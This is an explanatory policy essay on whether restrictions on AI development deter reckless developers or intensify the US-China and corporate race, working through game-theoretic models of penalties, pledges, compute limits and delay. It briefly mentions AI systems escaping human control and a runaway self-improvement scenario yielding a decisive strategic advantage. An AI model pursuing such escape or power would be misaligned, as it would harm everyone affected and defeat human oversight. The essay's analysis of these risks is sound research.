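# Restrictions on AI development: when they deter recklessness and when they speed up the race

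## How a restriction can both deter and accelerate

A restriction on AI development is any rule, agreement, pledge or denial of inputs that limits how fast or how far someone can develop artificial intelligence. Examples include a licence requirement for large training runs, a company's promise to stop at a certain level of danger, a ban on selling advanced chips to a foreign country, and a treaty that halts all developers. Supporters usually want to reduce the chance that a developer in a hurry causes a catastrophe, for instance by building a system that people can no longer control.

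Restrictions can both lower and raise that chance. Some developers respond by giving up reckless work they would otherwise have done, and the resulting fall in risk is the *deterrence benefit*. Others respond by speeding up or spending less on safety, and the resulting rise in risk is the *racing cost*. A single rule can have both effects, on different developers or on the same developer at different times. It makes the world safer only if the deterrence benefit is larger than the racing cost.

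### The competitors and the prize

Few companies or state programmes build the most capable AI systems of their time, and nearly all of these frontier developers are in the United States or China. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026), names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the American side and DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi on the Chinese side. The companies compete with one another, and so do the two governments. A rule that slows every American company equally may therefore ease the contest at home while worsening the one with China. Researchers tend to avoid the phrase "arms race", according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a single weapon. "Technology race" is more common.

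By most measures, the US lead over China in AI is measured in months. Wang estimates it at six to nine months and says the US has roughly seven times China's compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI). The research group Epoch AI found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average and never by less than four. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.

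Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), however, Kimi K3 got on average to step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models got to 28.5, so "erased" was too strong. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, interviewed in Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), called the gap "narrow and fragile", which seems about right. The gap of a few months is also roughly all the time that an American developer could spend on extra safety work before a Chinese rival drew level.

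Companies care so much about a few months partly because of money. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, who assume that firms see enormous value in being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. In their model, firms may keep racing even when the expected value of reaching AGI has turned negative. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

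Governments compete over AI for power. In President Trump's words, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research, which yields better AI systems that speed it up further, until one country has machines far cleverer than any human. A small lead might therefore grow into a very large one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the extreme case, the ability to get one's way across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

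None of this is certain. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligence, and others who think spies would soon pass any advantage to rival countries. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence at all, since neither its public statements nor its level of secrecy suggests that it is. But a mistaken belief can still drive a race, because a government convinced that the first to build superintelligence takes everything will act on that conviction, and its rivals will respond.

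### Whom a restriction binds

The most useful way to sort restrictions is by who has to obey them. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes restraint that one actor can exercise alone from restraint that several actors exercise together. Four groups are more useful here.

A single company may choose to slow down. If it is ahead, it can use up its lead on safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". If it is not ahead, slowing down means dropping out of the race. The main attraction of slowing down alone is that nobody else has to agree, but every other developer carries on. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, name this weakness as one obstacle to the slowdown that several heads of American AI companies endorsed in September 2026.

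A national law can require every AI developer in the country to show an independent regulator a safety case, a documented argument that the developer's next step is safe, before taking that step. The companies still compete and keep their secrets, and the regulator doesn't build AI, much as an aviation authority certifies aircraft without making them. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such laws, but they don't bind companies abroad.

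A government can aim a restriction at a rival country, as the United States does with its controls on chip exports to China. The restriction may widen the lead of the country that imposes it, but it doesn't require that country to spend the extra time on safety.

A common rule binds every competitor at once. It may rest on consent, as a treaty does, or one dominant power may impose it on the rest. Carlsmith treats these as two ends of a spectrum. If a common rule works, no unrestricted rival is left to take the lead. It also needs the most infrastructure, because countries that distrust one another have to check what the others are doing.

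### How a restriction deters

The simplest way a restriction deters is through the expected penalty. Suppose a reckless shortcut is worth $1 billion to a company, the fine is $3 billion, and inspectors have a one-in-four chance of discovering it. The expected fine is $750 million, so the shortcut still pays. If the chance of discovery rises to one in two, the expected fine becomes $1.5 billion and the shortcut no longer pays. Carlsmith thinks that a government that bans something and seriously tries to enforce the ban usually achieves at least a strong deterrent, and points to existing bans on chemical and biological weapons research. But he concedes that the temptation to run an illegal AI project would be stronger than in those cases.

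The effect of a restriction then depends on whether violations can be detected, and some are much easier to detect than others. Frontier training needs large data centres full of specialised chips, and only a handful of companies make those chips and the machines used to produce them. Research on algorithms involves far less that an inspector could see or count. Carlsmith gives the Soviet Union as a warning example, because it ran a huge biological weapons programme for years under a convention that lacked effective verification. Inspections must also uncover cheating early enough for others to respond, or they won't deter it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) links what deterrence requires to the length of this response window, the period in which others can discover a secret advance and still do something about it.

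A restriction can also reduce the reward for winning the race. If no company may move on to its next system until a regulator has accepted its safety case, a firm gains less by skimping on safety to finish early. This should work well on companies that want customers, but less well on a government that wants military power and answers to no regulator.

Finally, states can threaten to respond with sanctions, sabotage or, in the extreme, a strike on a data centre. Carlsmith sees a role for such threats as a backstop, and raises the idea of building approved data centres where the other side could hit them if an agreement broke down, but finds a system that depends on mutual sabotage "dangerously unstable". Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, though they think war is more likely once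 a runaway advance is clearly under way. If they are right, the threat is weakest early on, when stopping would be easiest.

### Five routes to acceleration

The most familiar way a restriction can speed up the race is by **letting rivals it doesn't bind catch up** while the leader pauses, even on poor hardware. According to a 2024 estimate that Carlsmith cites, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the paused leader's level in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. These figures are rough, since a pause might slow algorithmic work and automated research might speed it up.

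A rival that catches up intensifies the race only if the restriction makes it speed up or take less care, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the University of Chicago model, when a firm credibly commits to going slower and safer, its competitors slow down too. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a race game chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, which suggests that restrictions meant to put a rival behind could make it less careful.

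Developers may also **rush before the start date**. Legislators normally give notice of a new law, and the work it will forbid stays legal until it takes effect. A company that expects a cap on training runs in January has reason to start its biggest run in December, to stockpile chips, or to release a model before testing is complete. The incentive is stronger if the rule exempts existing systems.

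A restriction can also lead **rivals to replace what they are denied**. A country that cannot buy chips has a reason to learn to make them. Wang's Hoover Institution article describes Chinese engineers working on both algorithms and chip fabrication to get around the shortage, while Beijing presses its own laboratories to buy domestic chips. Wang also thinks those chips need at least another decade to come close to American ones. On that estimate, the restriction would remain effective for years, but the United States would have less left to withhold once Chinese chips improved.

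During a pause, **capacity accumulates for a later jump**. Chip factories keep running and researchers keep having ideas, which builds up an unused stock usually called a compute overhang. When the pause ends, developers can apply the whole stock at once, and capabilities may jump instead of rising gradually. In an older dispute about this effect, the safety company Conjecture quotes an argument that holding back a particular training method would let people underestimate AI for longer, making progress slower now but faster later. Conjecture replied that progress speeds up further progress, so even a small push today brings the dangerous system noticeably closer. Who is right depends on how much of the lost time developers make up after a delay. Even a delay they make up in full could be worth having if safety researchers used it well, provided the jump afterwards didn't produce systems too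 advanced for what they had learned.

The last way a restriction can speed up the race is by **looking hostile or driving work into secrecy**. Rendall and colleagues think China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to race if the belief that there is a race spreads. Chip controls that one government describes as a safety measure can easily look to the other like an attempt to win. If neither government can verify that the other has stopped its research on algorithms, each may assume that the work continues and carry on too, a prisoner's dilemma familiar from arms control. Fudenberg and Koh show that secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain even between companies, because a firm that can conceal its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

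A rule that binds every developer prevents unrestricted rivals from gaining ground, at least while everyone obeys it. Developers could still rush to finish work before the rule takes effect or continue in secret, and advances in hardware and methods could still create an overhang, which would allow a sudden jump in capability once the rule is lifted. Restrictions that one country aims at another carry most of the risk that the target will develop its own substitutes or become more hostile.

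### An invented example with two developers

Suppose that, without restrictions, developer A has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and developer B has a 20 percent chance, and that the two chances are independent. Catastrophe is avoided only if neither developer causes one, so the total risk is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44 percent. Now suppose a rule that binds only A cuts A's risk to 15 percent. The new total risk depends on how B responds.

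| Case | A's risk | B's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 30% | 20% | 44% |
| Rule, B slows down too | 15% | 15% | 27.75% |
| Rule, B does not react | 15% | 20% | 32% |
| Rule, B races | 15% | 30% | 40.5% |
| Rule, B races harder | 15% | 35% | 44.75% |

If B does not react, the rule's deterrence benefit is a 12-point cut in the total risk. If B's risk rises to 30 percent, racing adds back 8.5 points and the rule is still worth having. At 35 percent, racing adds back 12.75 points and the world is slightly worse off than with no rule. The rule breaks even when B's risk is about 34 percent, where 0.85 × (1 − B's risk) equals the original 0.56.

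So B can become much more dangerous before the rule backfires. How much more depends on how much the rule reduces A's risk. If it had cut A's risk only to 25 percent, the break-even risk for B would be about 25 percent, and a modest reaction from B would wipe out the gain.

The result also depends on whether A's and B's risks are independent. If A and B instead use methods so similar that the same flaws would cause both to fail, the total risk is the larger of the two. The total then starts at 30 percent, and the rule stops helping once B's risk reaches 30 percent.

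The example leaves out the benefits lost to delay, such as any medicine or protection that safe AI would have brought. Carlsmith roughly estimates that further delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from uncontrolled AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, assuming a background risk of 0.75 percent a year for individual death and 0.1 percent a year for existential catastrophes unrelated to AI. The example also leaves out misuse, where a system does exactly what a malicious owner asks. And it treats A and B as interchangeable, which many people would not do if B were an authoritarian state or if enforcing the rule meant giving one government control over everybody's AI. This concentration of power is Carlsmith's most salient worry about restrictions backfiring.

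Filling in the table for an actual restriction requires knowing how much it lowers the *risk* from the developers it binds, as distinct from their speed. It also requires knowing whether everyone else speeds up or slows down in response, and by how much. In the University of Chicago model, rivals slow down, while others expect them to race. One would also need to know how long a lead the bound developer had, how much work was brought forward to beat the start date, how much of the delay lasted after the restriction ended, and whether anyone could have detected a secret programme in time to respond.

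## Models of penalties for unsafe developers

Data on how AI developers respond to penalties are scarce, so researchers use models. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) described a race in which each developer either works safely or cuts corners. In later papers they added penalties, rewards, pledges and unequal connections between developers. They warn that penalising every unsafe developer helps at some levels of danger and does harm at others, a conclusion that depends on an assumption about who suffers when something goes wrong.

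### The race

Two developers compete for a large prize, B, which goes to whoever first completes W rounds of development. In each round they also divide a small income, b, from the AI products they already sell, in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost c every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer doesn't pay this cost and moves at a higher speed, s, so it finishes in W/s rounds and beats any safe rival. Two developers of the same kind finish together and split the prize.

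The drawback of unsafe work is a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything the unsafe developer has earned. (A developer that cuts corners in only half of the rounds runs half the risk.)

Han and colleagues mostly use B = 10,000, W = 100, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. These values give the following average payoffs per round.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
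| Safe developer | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe developer | 152.4 × (1 − p_r) | 77 × (1 − p_r) |

Two safe developers each get half of a prize worth 100 a round, plus 2 in income, minus a cost of 1. A safe developer with an unsafe rival gets no prize and only 0.6 a round from the market, so being the only safe developer is unattractive.

The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers imitate successful strategies rather than calculate their best move. In a population of 100 developers, one developer at a time compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much higher the other's payoff is and β is how strongly payoffs influence imitation. With β = 0.1, a developer copies another that is 10 points better off about 73 percent of the time, and one that is doing equally well half the time. Occasionally, a developer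 tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues then calculate the share of time the population spends being safe or unsafe in the long run.

For large populations, a shortcut called risk dominance identifies which of two strategies is more likely to take over. It is the strategy that earns more against an opponent equally likely to use either one.

### Three regions

Two comparisons divide the model into regions. One is between a world where everyone is safe and a world where everyone is unsafe. When the prize is much larger than the market income, b and c hardly matter. Safe developers get B/2W a round each, and unsafe ones get (1 − p_r) × sB/2W. Safety is therefore better for the group when

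p_r > 1 − 1/s.

The other comparison is about which strategy spreads. Over one safe and one unsafe opponent, a safe developer earns B/2W in total, all of it from the safe one. An unsafe developer earns the whole prize from the safe opponent and half from the unsafe one, which comes to (1 − p_r) × 3sB/2W. Safety therefore spreads only when

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the two boundaries are at 33 percent and 78 percent. The table shows one worked case in each region, using the payoffs above.

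| Region | p_r | Payoff if all are safe | Payoff if all are unsafe | Safe developer's total over both opponents | Unsafe developer's total over both opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance zone | 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 51.6 | 22.9 |
| Dilemma zone | 60% | 51 | 30.8 | 51.6 | 91.8 |
| Innovation zone | 10% | 51 | 69.3 | 51.6 | 206.5 |

In the compliance zone, safety is best and developers choose it, because unsafe work is too likely to ruin them. However, developers earn more by being safe only once about a sixth of the population is safe. A lone safe developer among unsafe rivals earns 0.6, while the others earn 7.7.

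In the dilemma zone, developers would all be better off choosing safety, but they don't. Each gets 51 if both are safe and 30.8 if both cut corners, yet a developer facing a safe rival can raise its own payoff from 51 to 61 by cutting corners. Developers in the innovation zone choose speed, which is also the best outcome there, because they reach the prize 50 percent faster and lose it only one time in ten.

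Tit for tat (starting safe and then copying the rival's last move) is a well-known solution to similar dilemmas, but it fails here because the unsafe developer gains a decisive lead in the first round. More competitors widen the dilemma zone, which runs from 33 to 94 percent with five teams, because a single reckless team is enough to beat all the careful ones.

### What a blanket penalty does

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added developers that always work safely and punish rivals that don't. Punishment slows both the rival and the punisher. In practice, the punishment could be reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate.

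Making the penalty a loss of speed is reasonable because losing current income hardly matters to an unsafe developer when the prize is close. The baseline model already included a simple form of regulation, in which an unsafe developer might be caught and earn nothing from the market that round. But a developer expecting 152.4 a round before risk would lose at most 2.4 of it. A fine tied to a company's current sales would probably deter little for the same reason. If the prize is worth far more than the company's present business, a penalty has to slow the company down or put the prize itself at risk.

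In the compliance zone the penalty changes nothing, because developers are already safe. In the dilemma zone it helps, even when it slows the punisher as much as the unsafe developer. If each loses 1.125 in speed, the unsafe developer drops to a quarter of its speed and the punisher stops. Punishers still prevail over unsafe developers at any disaster risk above about 56 percent, whereas plain safe developers needed a risk above 78 percent. Punishers ruin their chances against unsafe rivals but make up for it by doing well against one another. If the penalty stops both sides, the dilemma zone disappears.

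In the innovation zone, penalties that work well can leave society worse off. Suppose a punisher gives up 0.3 of its own speed to cut an unsafe rival's by 1.0. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, so the punisher wins the prize. Other developers imitate the winner, and safe behaviour spreads even when the disaster risk is only 10 percent. At that risk, moving everyone from unsafe to safe work lowers the average payoff by about a quarter, from 69.3 to 51. Han and colleagues use the term "over-regulation" for penalising fast development where it would have been better for society.

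In this model, over-regulation does harm only by delaying benefits. This differs from the racing cost, because no developer speeds up or becomes less careful in response to a penalty. The model also has no foreign rival beyond the regulator's reach, so it can help to judge whether deterrence is worth having but not whether a restriction would provoke a race.

A rule can also reduce safety. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models one company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. If the law sets a badly designed minimum for safety spending, the first company can rely on what the law forces the second to do and cut its own effort, leaving the product less safe than with no rule. In the model, better-designed minimums improved safety and left both companies better off. So a regulator who weakens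 a rule for fear of over-regulation may make the product less safe than it would be under either a strong rule or no rule.

### Rewards and pledges

An alternative to slowing unsafe developers is to speed up safe ones, for instance by sharing staff or knowledge. In the 2021 model, a rewarder is a developer that gives up some speed to make a safe rival faster. This improves on ordinary safe behaviour only if the rival gains more speed than the rewarder loses. If the rewarder gives up 1.5 and the rival gains 3.0, rewarders prevail over unsafe developers at any disaster risk above 44 percent.

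But rewarders remain rare, because a safe developer that accepts help and gives none always does better than one that gives it. Rewarders therefore mainly help other types of developer spread. In the dilemma zone, penalties reduced unsafe work at least as much as rewards did, except where a reward took a lot from the giver and gave the recipient far more. In the innovation zone, rewards did no damage, because freeloaders displaced the rewarders and unsafe developers then displaced the freeloaders. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk of a new technology is unknown, and penalties when regulators can establish early that it is high. Their rewards also bring the prize closer, which is treated as pure gain in the model, but anyone who thinks the world needs more time before very capable AI arrives would disagree.

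*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which each developer may first pledge to work safely. The pledge takes effect only if both sides make it. Developers who pledge and then cheat face a penalty from either the other party or an outside institution, while those who never pledge may cut corners without penalty.

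Under the scheme, unsafe developers who had honestly refused to pledge prevailed in the innovation zone, and safe behaviour prevailed in the other two regions. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compared this scheme with a blanket penalty and found that only the blanket penalty suppressed beneficial risk-taking.

Pledges work this well because a developer that pledges still cuts corners when its rival has not pledged. It earns 51 a round against another pledger and 77 × (1 − p_r) against anyone else, while a developer that refuses to pledge earns 77 × (1 − p_r) against everybody. Ignoring the small cost of making a pledge, a developer therefore does better by pledging when 51 is more than 77 × (1 − p_r), which happens when the disaster risk p_r is above roughly a third. Safety becomes better for the group at almost exactly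 the same level of risk, so developers make the right choice without a regulator having to estimate the risk.

The scheme still has two weaknesses. If the penalty for broken pledges is inefficient, some developers pledge and then cheat. The scheme also relies on the threat of a race, since a developer that refuses to pledge can expect its rival to cut corners too.

### Short races, long races and well-connected developers

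All of these results are for a short race, in which the prize, averaged over the rounds, is much larger than the income from each round. If W is 1,000,000 instead of 100, the same prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so developers care about their current products and speed matters little. The chance of getting caught starts to matter, because it puts most of an unsafe developer's earnings at risk.

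Han and colleagues find that the dilemma then reverses, and developers can be too careful. With no monitoring, unsafe work is better for the group when the disaster risk is below 50 percent, but developers who play tit for tat prevail over unsafe ones when the risk is above 25 percent. Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking when the risk is between 25 and 50 percent.

That suggestion is somewhat doubtful, because a tit-for-tat developer facing an unsafe rival cuts corners from the second round on, yet the payoff formula assigns it no risk of causing a disaster of its own. If it ran the same risk as the rival it copies, its threshold would rise from 25 to 50 percent and this gap would close. More monitoring creates a separate reason for excessive caution, because frequent detection makes even low-risk corner-cutting unprofitable.

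The short race is the better match for frontier AI, at least if companies value being first to AGI as highly as the University of Chicago model assumes. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) concluded in an article for general readers that the races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate, and that one rule for all races would produce poor results. Their short race exaggerates the temptation to cut corners in one respect, because the winner takes the whole prize. If runners-up kept a share, cutting corners would gain a developer less. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all contests.

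Another simplification is that every developer competes with every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed about a thousand developers on networks where each competes with and imitates only its neighbours. A regular grid, with four neighbours each, made almost no difference. In the short-race dilemma zone, unsafe work fell considerably but did not disappear when a few hubs had very many connections and most developers had few.

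The most connected developers, or hubs, tended to prefer safety in short races, and others copied them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made these hubs permanently safe, unsafe work in the dilemma zone fell sharply, while the innovation zone lost speed only gradually. In long races, making just the largest hub permanently safe was usually enough to make the whole population safe, including where unsafe work would have been better for everyone.

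There is little evidence that a regulator could bind a few leading companies and rely on the others to imitate them. The benefit of hubs nearly vanished when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, so it depends on hubs earning more because they compete in more races. A network of a thousand firms with about four connections each also looks more like a broad software market than a handful of frontier developers who all compete directly.

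### Who bears the disaster

In the baseline model, the unsafe developer loses its earnings in a disaster and nobody else loses anything. The 2021 paper on incentives defends this by arguing that AI risk falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone, but the payoffs leave out users' losses. Later experiments adopted the same assumption. Only the unsafe player bears the risk in both the game that people played in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and the version for language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

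Han and colleagues tested a version in which disaster spreads to the safe rival, and reported that the short-race regions did not move. This test is much weaker than it sounds. The safe rival loses a share of its payoff, but it has already lost the prize and has only 0.6 a round left. At a disaster risk of 60 percent, full sharing reduces that to 0.24. The unsafe developer's payoff doesn't change, and people outside the race still lose nothing.

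Adding outsiders is easy. Suppose a disaster costs them h times the value of the prize. With everyone safe, the race is worth B/W a round to the world. With everyone unsafe, it is worth s × [(1 − p_r) − h × p_r] × B/W. Speed is then better for society only when

p_r < (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h).

| Harm to outsiders, compared with the prize | Speed is best only if disaster risk is below (s = 1.5) |
|---|---|
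| None (the original model) | 33% |
| Equal to the prize | 17% |
| 9 times the prize | 3.3% |
| 99 times the prize | 0.33% |

Developers don't bear the harm to outsiders, so their choices stay the same. They still cut corners at any disaster risk below 78 percent. Everything the innovation zone loses therefore goes to the dilemma zone, where penalties help. In the earlier example with a 10 percent risk, a blanket penalty was over-regulation, but it becomes the right policy once harm to outsiders exceeds about 2.3 times the prize.

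The ranking of the gentler alternatives also changes. When the risk is 10 percent and the harm is nine times the prize, society is better off with safety, but developers still earn more by refusing to pledge, because the pledge scheme depends on their own payoffs, which haven't changed. Unsafe developers also remain dominant under rewards. Both schemes leave fast developers alone, which was an advantage in the innovation zone but is a flaw here, and only the blanket penalty can make developers safe.

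Other considerations weaken the case for a penalty. Outsiders would also gain from the prize, for instance through better medicine, so h should measure the harm against the whole gain, not just the developer's share. The model also overstates the benefit of any policy that produces more safe developers, because it assumes they never cause disasters. If careful work still carried a substantial risk, a penalty would achieve less.

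The case against blanket penalties therefore holds for products whose failures mostly hurt the company that made them. A firm that rushes out bad marketing software may lose its customers, and a regulator who punishes it for haste could easily do more harm than good. For a disaster that kills large numbers of people, the case holds only if the risk from unsafe work is very small, far below the one-in-three threshold in the original model. Other models start from the opposite assumption. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes one by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which a disaster destroys all the value of the technology for everyone.

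## Models of companies that share the risk of catastrophe

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published their model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016, and economists who study AI races still use it as a starting point. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* sets out a version in which each firm's capability determines how fast it could develop transformative AI without precautions, and every precaution slows the firm down. A firm with a capability of 8 that gives up 3 for safety is left with 5, and loses to a firm with a capability of 6 that takes no precautions. Each firm therefore has a reason to be slightly less careful than its rival, and safety falls at both.

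How far safety falls depends partly on "enmity", or how much a firm minds a rival's victory compared with a disaster. A firm that minds both equally will run almost any risk to win, while one that would be nearly as happy for its rival to win has little reason to hurry. Safety also falls less when firms differ widely in capability, because a strong firm then gives up only a small part of its advantage by being careful.

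In the 2016 model, each firm chooses once and cannot observe or respond to the others. Economists have since added limited resources, the passage of time and firms that can see when a rival stops. With these additions, the models can show how firms might respond to a restriction.

### Limiting each firm's resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents the University of Chicago model, in which firms may keep racing for a prize that is no longer worth the risk. The model also covers limits on inputs such as chips. It assumes that each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

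Limiting each firm's resources always delays AGI. It also makes AGI less dangerous when it arrives if the number of competing firms is above a critical number, but more dangerous if there are fewer firms than that. The critical number is the number of firms at which a firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI turns negative. It is not fixed, and would presumably be lower if catastrophe were harder to prevent.

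According to UChicago Harris (2026), part of the intuition is that firms with few rivals and plenty of resources can spend on safety as well as capability, so taking resources away from them reduces both.

The effect of extra resources probably reverses because the value firms place on getting AGI sooner changes. When firms expect AGI to be worth having, they hurry partly to get it sooner. Extra resources bring it close anyway, so hurrying more gains little and more of the money can go to safety. When firms expect AGI to be a net loss, they would rather it came late, which restrains them a little. Extra resources weaken that restraint because AGI will then come soon whatever any one firm does, and each firm still wants to beat the others.

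A cap on each company's compute could therefore make the race more dangerous even if nobody speeds up, because a few leading firms might respond by skimping on safety. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This would also leave fewer companies in control of AI.

### What a month of delay is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much faster competing firms develop AI than they would under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

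Each firm divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Compute doubles every six months whatever the firms do. Better AI models also speed up research, so with the same compute it goes ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. A firm at full speed therefore takes about 15 months to get halfway up the model's scale of capability.

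The danger comes both from using a capable model, which adds risk every month, and from training a stronger one, whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent.

Delay can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, because companies reach each stage with more safety knowledge but also spend longer in it. Gan measures the net effect as the value of a month, V, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard. The cumulative hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe might occur, added up over time. A rate of 1 percent a month for a year gives 0.12, or about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. If V is 1 percent, another month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01.

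V is positive only if safety research makes progress. When Gan sets that progress to zero, delay only prolongs the exposure, and firms would not slow down at all, whether racing or under a common rule. The results below will therefore not persuade people who doubt that extra time would make AI safer.

Now suppose that one rule sets the same research share for every firm, at whatever level gives them the largest joint profit. Nobody gains or loses ground to a rival, so the only cost of another month is that profits arrive later. With a discount rate of r a month, the rule keeps slowing research until

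V = r.

A firm that decides alone gets much less for its patience. If one of N firms slows down, the total hazard falls by only V/N, because the other firms' systems are as dangerous as before. The firm also falls behind and becomes less likely to win the commercial prize. This costs it k(N − 1)p/N a month, where k is the contest sensitivity (how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning) and p is the prize's share of the industry's value. Setting V/N equal to r plus this cost, and multiplying by N, gives the point where a racing firm stops slowing down:

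V = Nr + k(N − 1)p.

Gan uses three firms, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a contest sensitivity of 7.5 percent a month and a prize share of one half. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by at least 0.25 percent. For a racing firm, the cut must be at least (3 × 0.25) + (7.5 × 2 × 0.5), or about 8.3 percent, which is 33 times as large.

| Who sets the pace | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
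|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing firms | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing firms | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing firms | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 69-month result is less realistic than it looks. A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a complete halt, and firms finish within six years only because their compute grows about 2,900-fold in that time. A rule that delays AI by at most a year is closer to what a government might attempt, and it would still cut the risk by 28 percentage points.

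The common rule also serves the firms' joint profit. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which would be a reason to go even slower, and what customers lose by waiting.

### What one firm can achieve, and when rivals speed up

If one firm cuts its research to the common-rule level of 0.06 percent, its two rivals also slow down, but only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Milder restraint by one firm achieves a similar share of the reduction from a matching common rule. If one firm cuts its research to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do the same.

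Rivals don't always slow down. For small steps by firms that start level, Gan derives a condition based on the ratio of the prize to what each firm would be worth without it. Rivals slow down if this ratio is above N(N − 2) and speed up if it is below.

| Number of firms | Rivals speed up if the prize is less than |
|---|---|
| 2 | never |
| 3 | 3 times a firm's other value |
| 4 | 8 times |
| 5 | 15 times |

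When one firm slows down, the others become more likely to win, which can lead them either to speed up or to slow down too. Speed changes a firm's odds most when its chance of winning is about even. When several firms are equally matched, each has a less than even chance, so one firm slowing down moves the others closer to even and makes speed more effective for them. But if the prize is very large, a firm whose odds have just improved already has large expected winnings, and a slightly better chance would increase them by only a small proportion, so the firm slows down.

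Gan's main case has three firms and a ratio of exactly 3, so rivals don't respond to a small step toward caution but do slow down after a large one. The University of Chicago result that rivals follow a firm that commits to caution therefore does not always hold. The more firms there are, the larger the prize must be before rivals respond to one firm's restraint by slowing down too.

Firms react differently to a mandatory safety share, which leads them to speed up. Suppose a law makes every firm devote 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5 percent. Since AI is now safer at any given speed, going faster adds less risk, and the firms raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute by taking compute away from customers. The risk of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent, whereas it would fall to 4.1 percent with the same safety share and a common rule on speed.

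Something similar happens if safety research becomes more productive. A 25 percent improvement would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if firms kept to their old speed, but they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the gain in safety. This effect is also relevant to agreements that cover safety but don't limit speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026.

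In theory, if every firm published all its capability findings immediately, firms would slow to the same pace as under a common rule, without a regulator. No firm could get ahead, and each firm's research would move all of them closer to danger. In practice, firms would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read the rest.

### How far to trust the numbers

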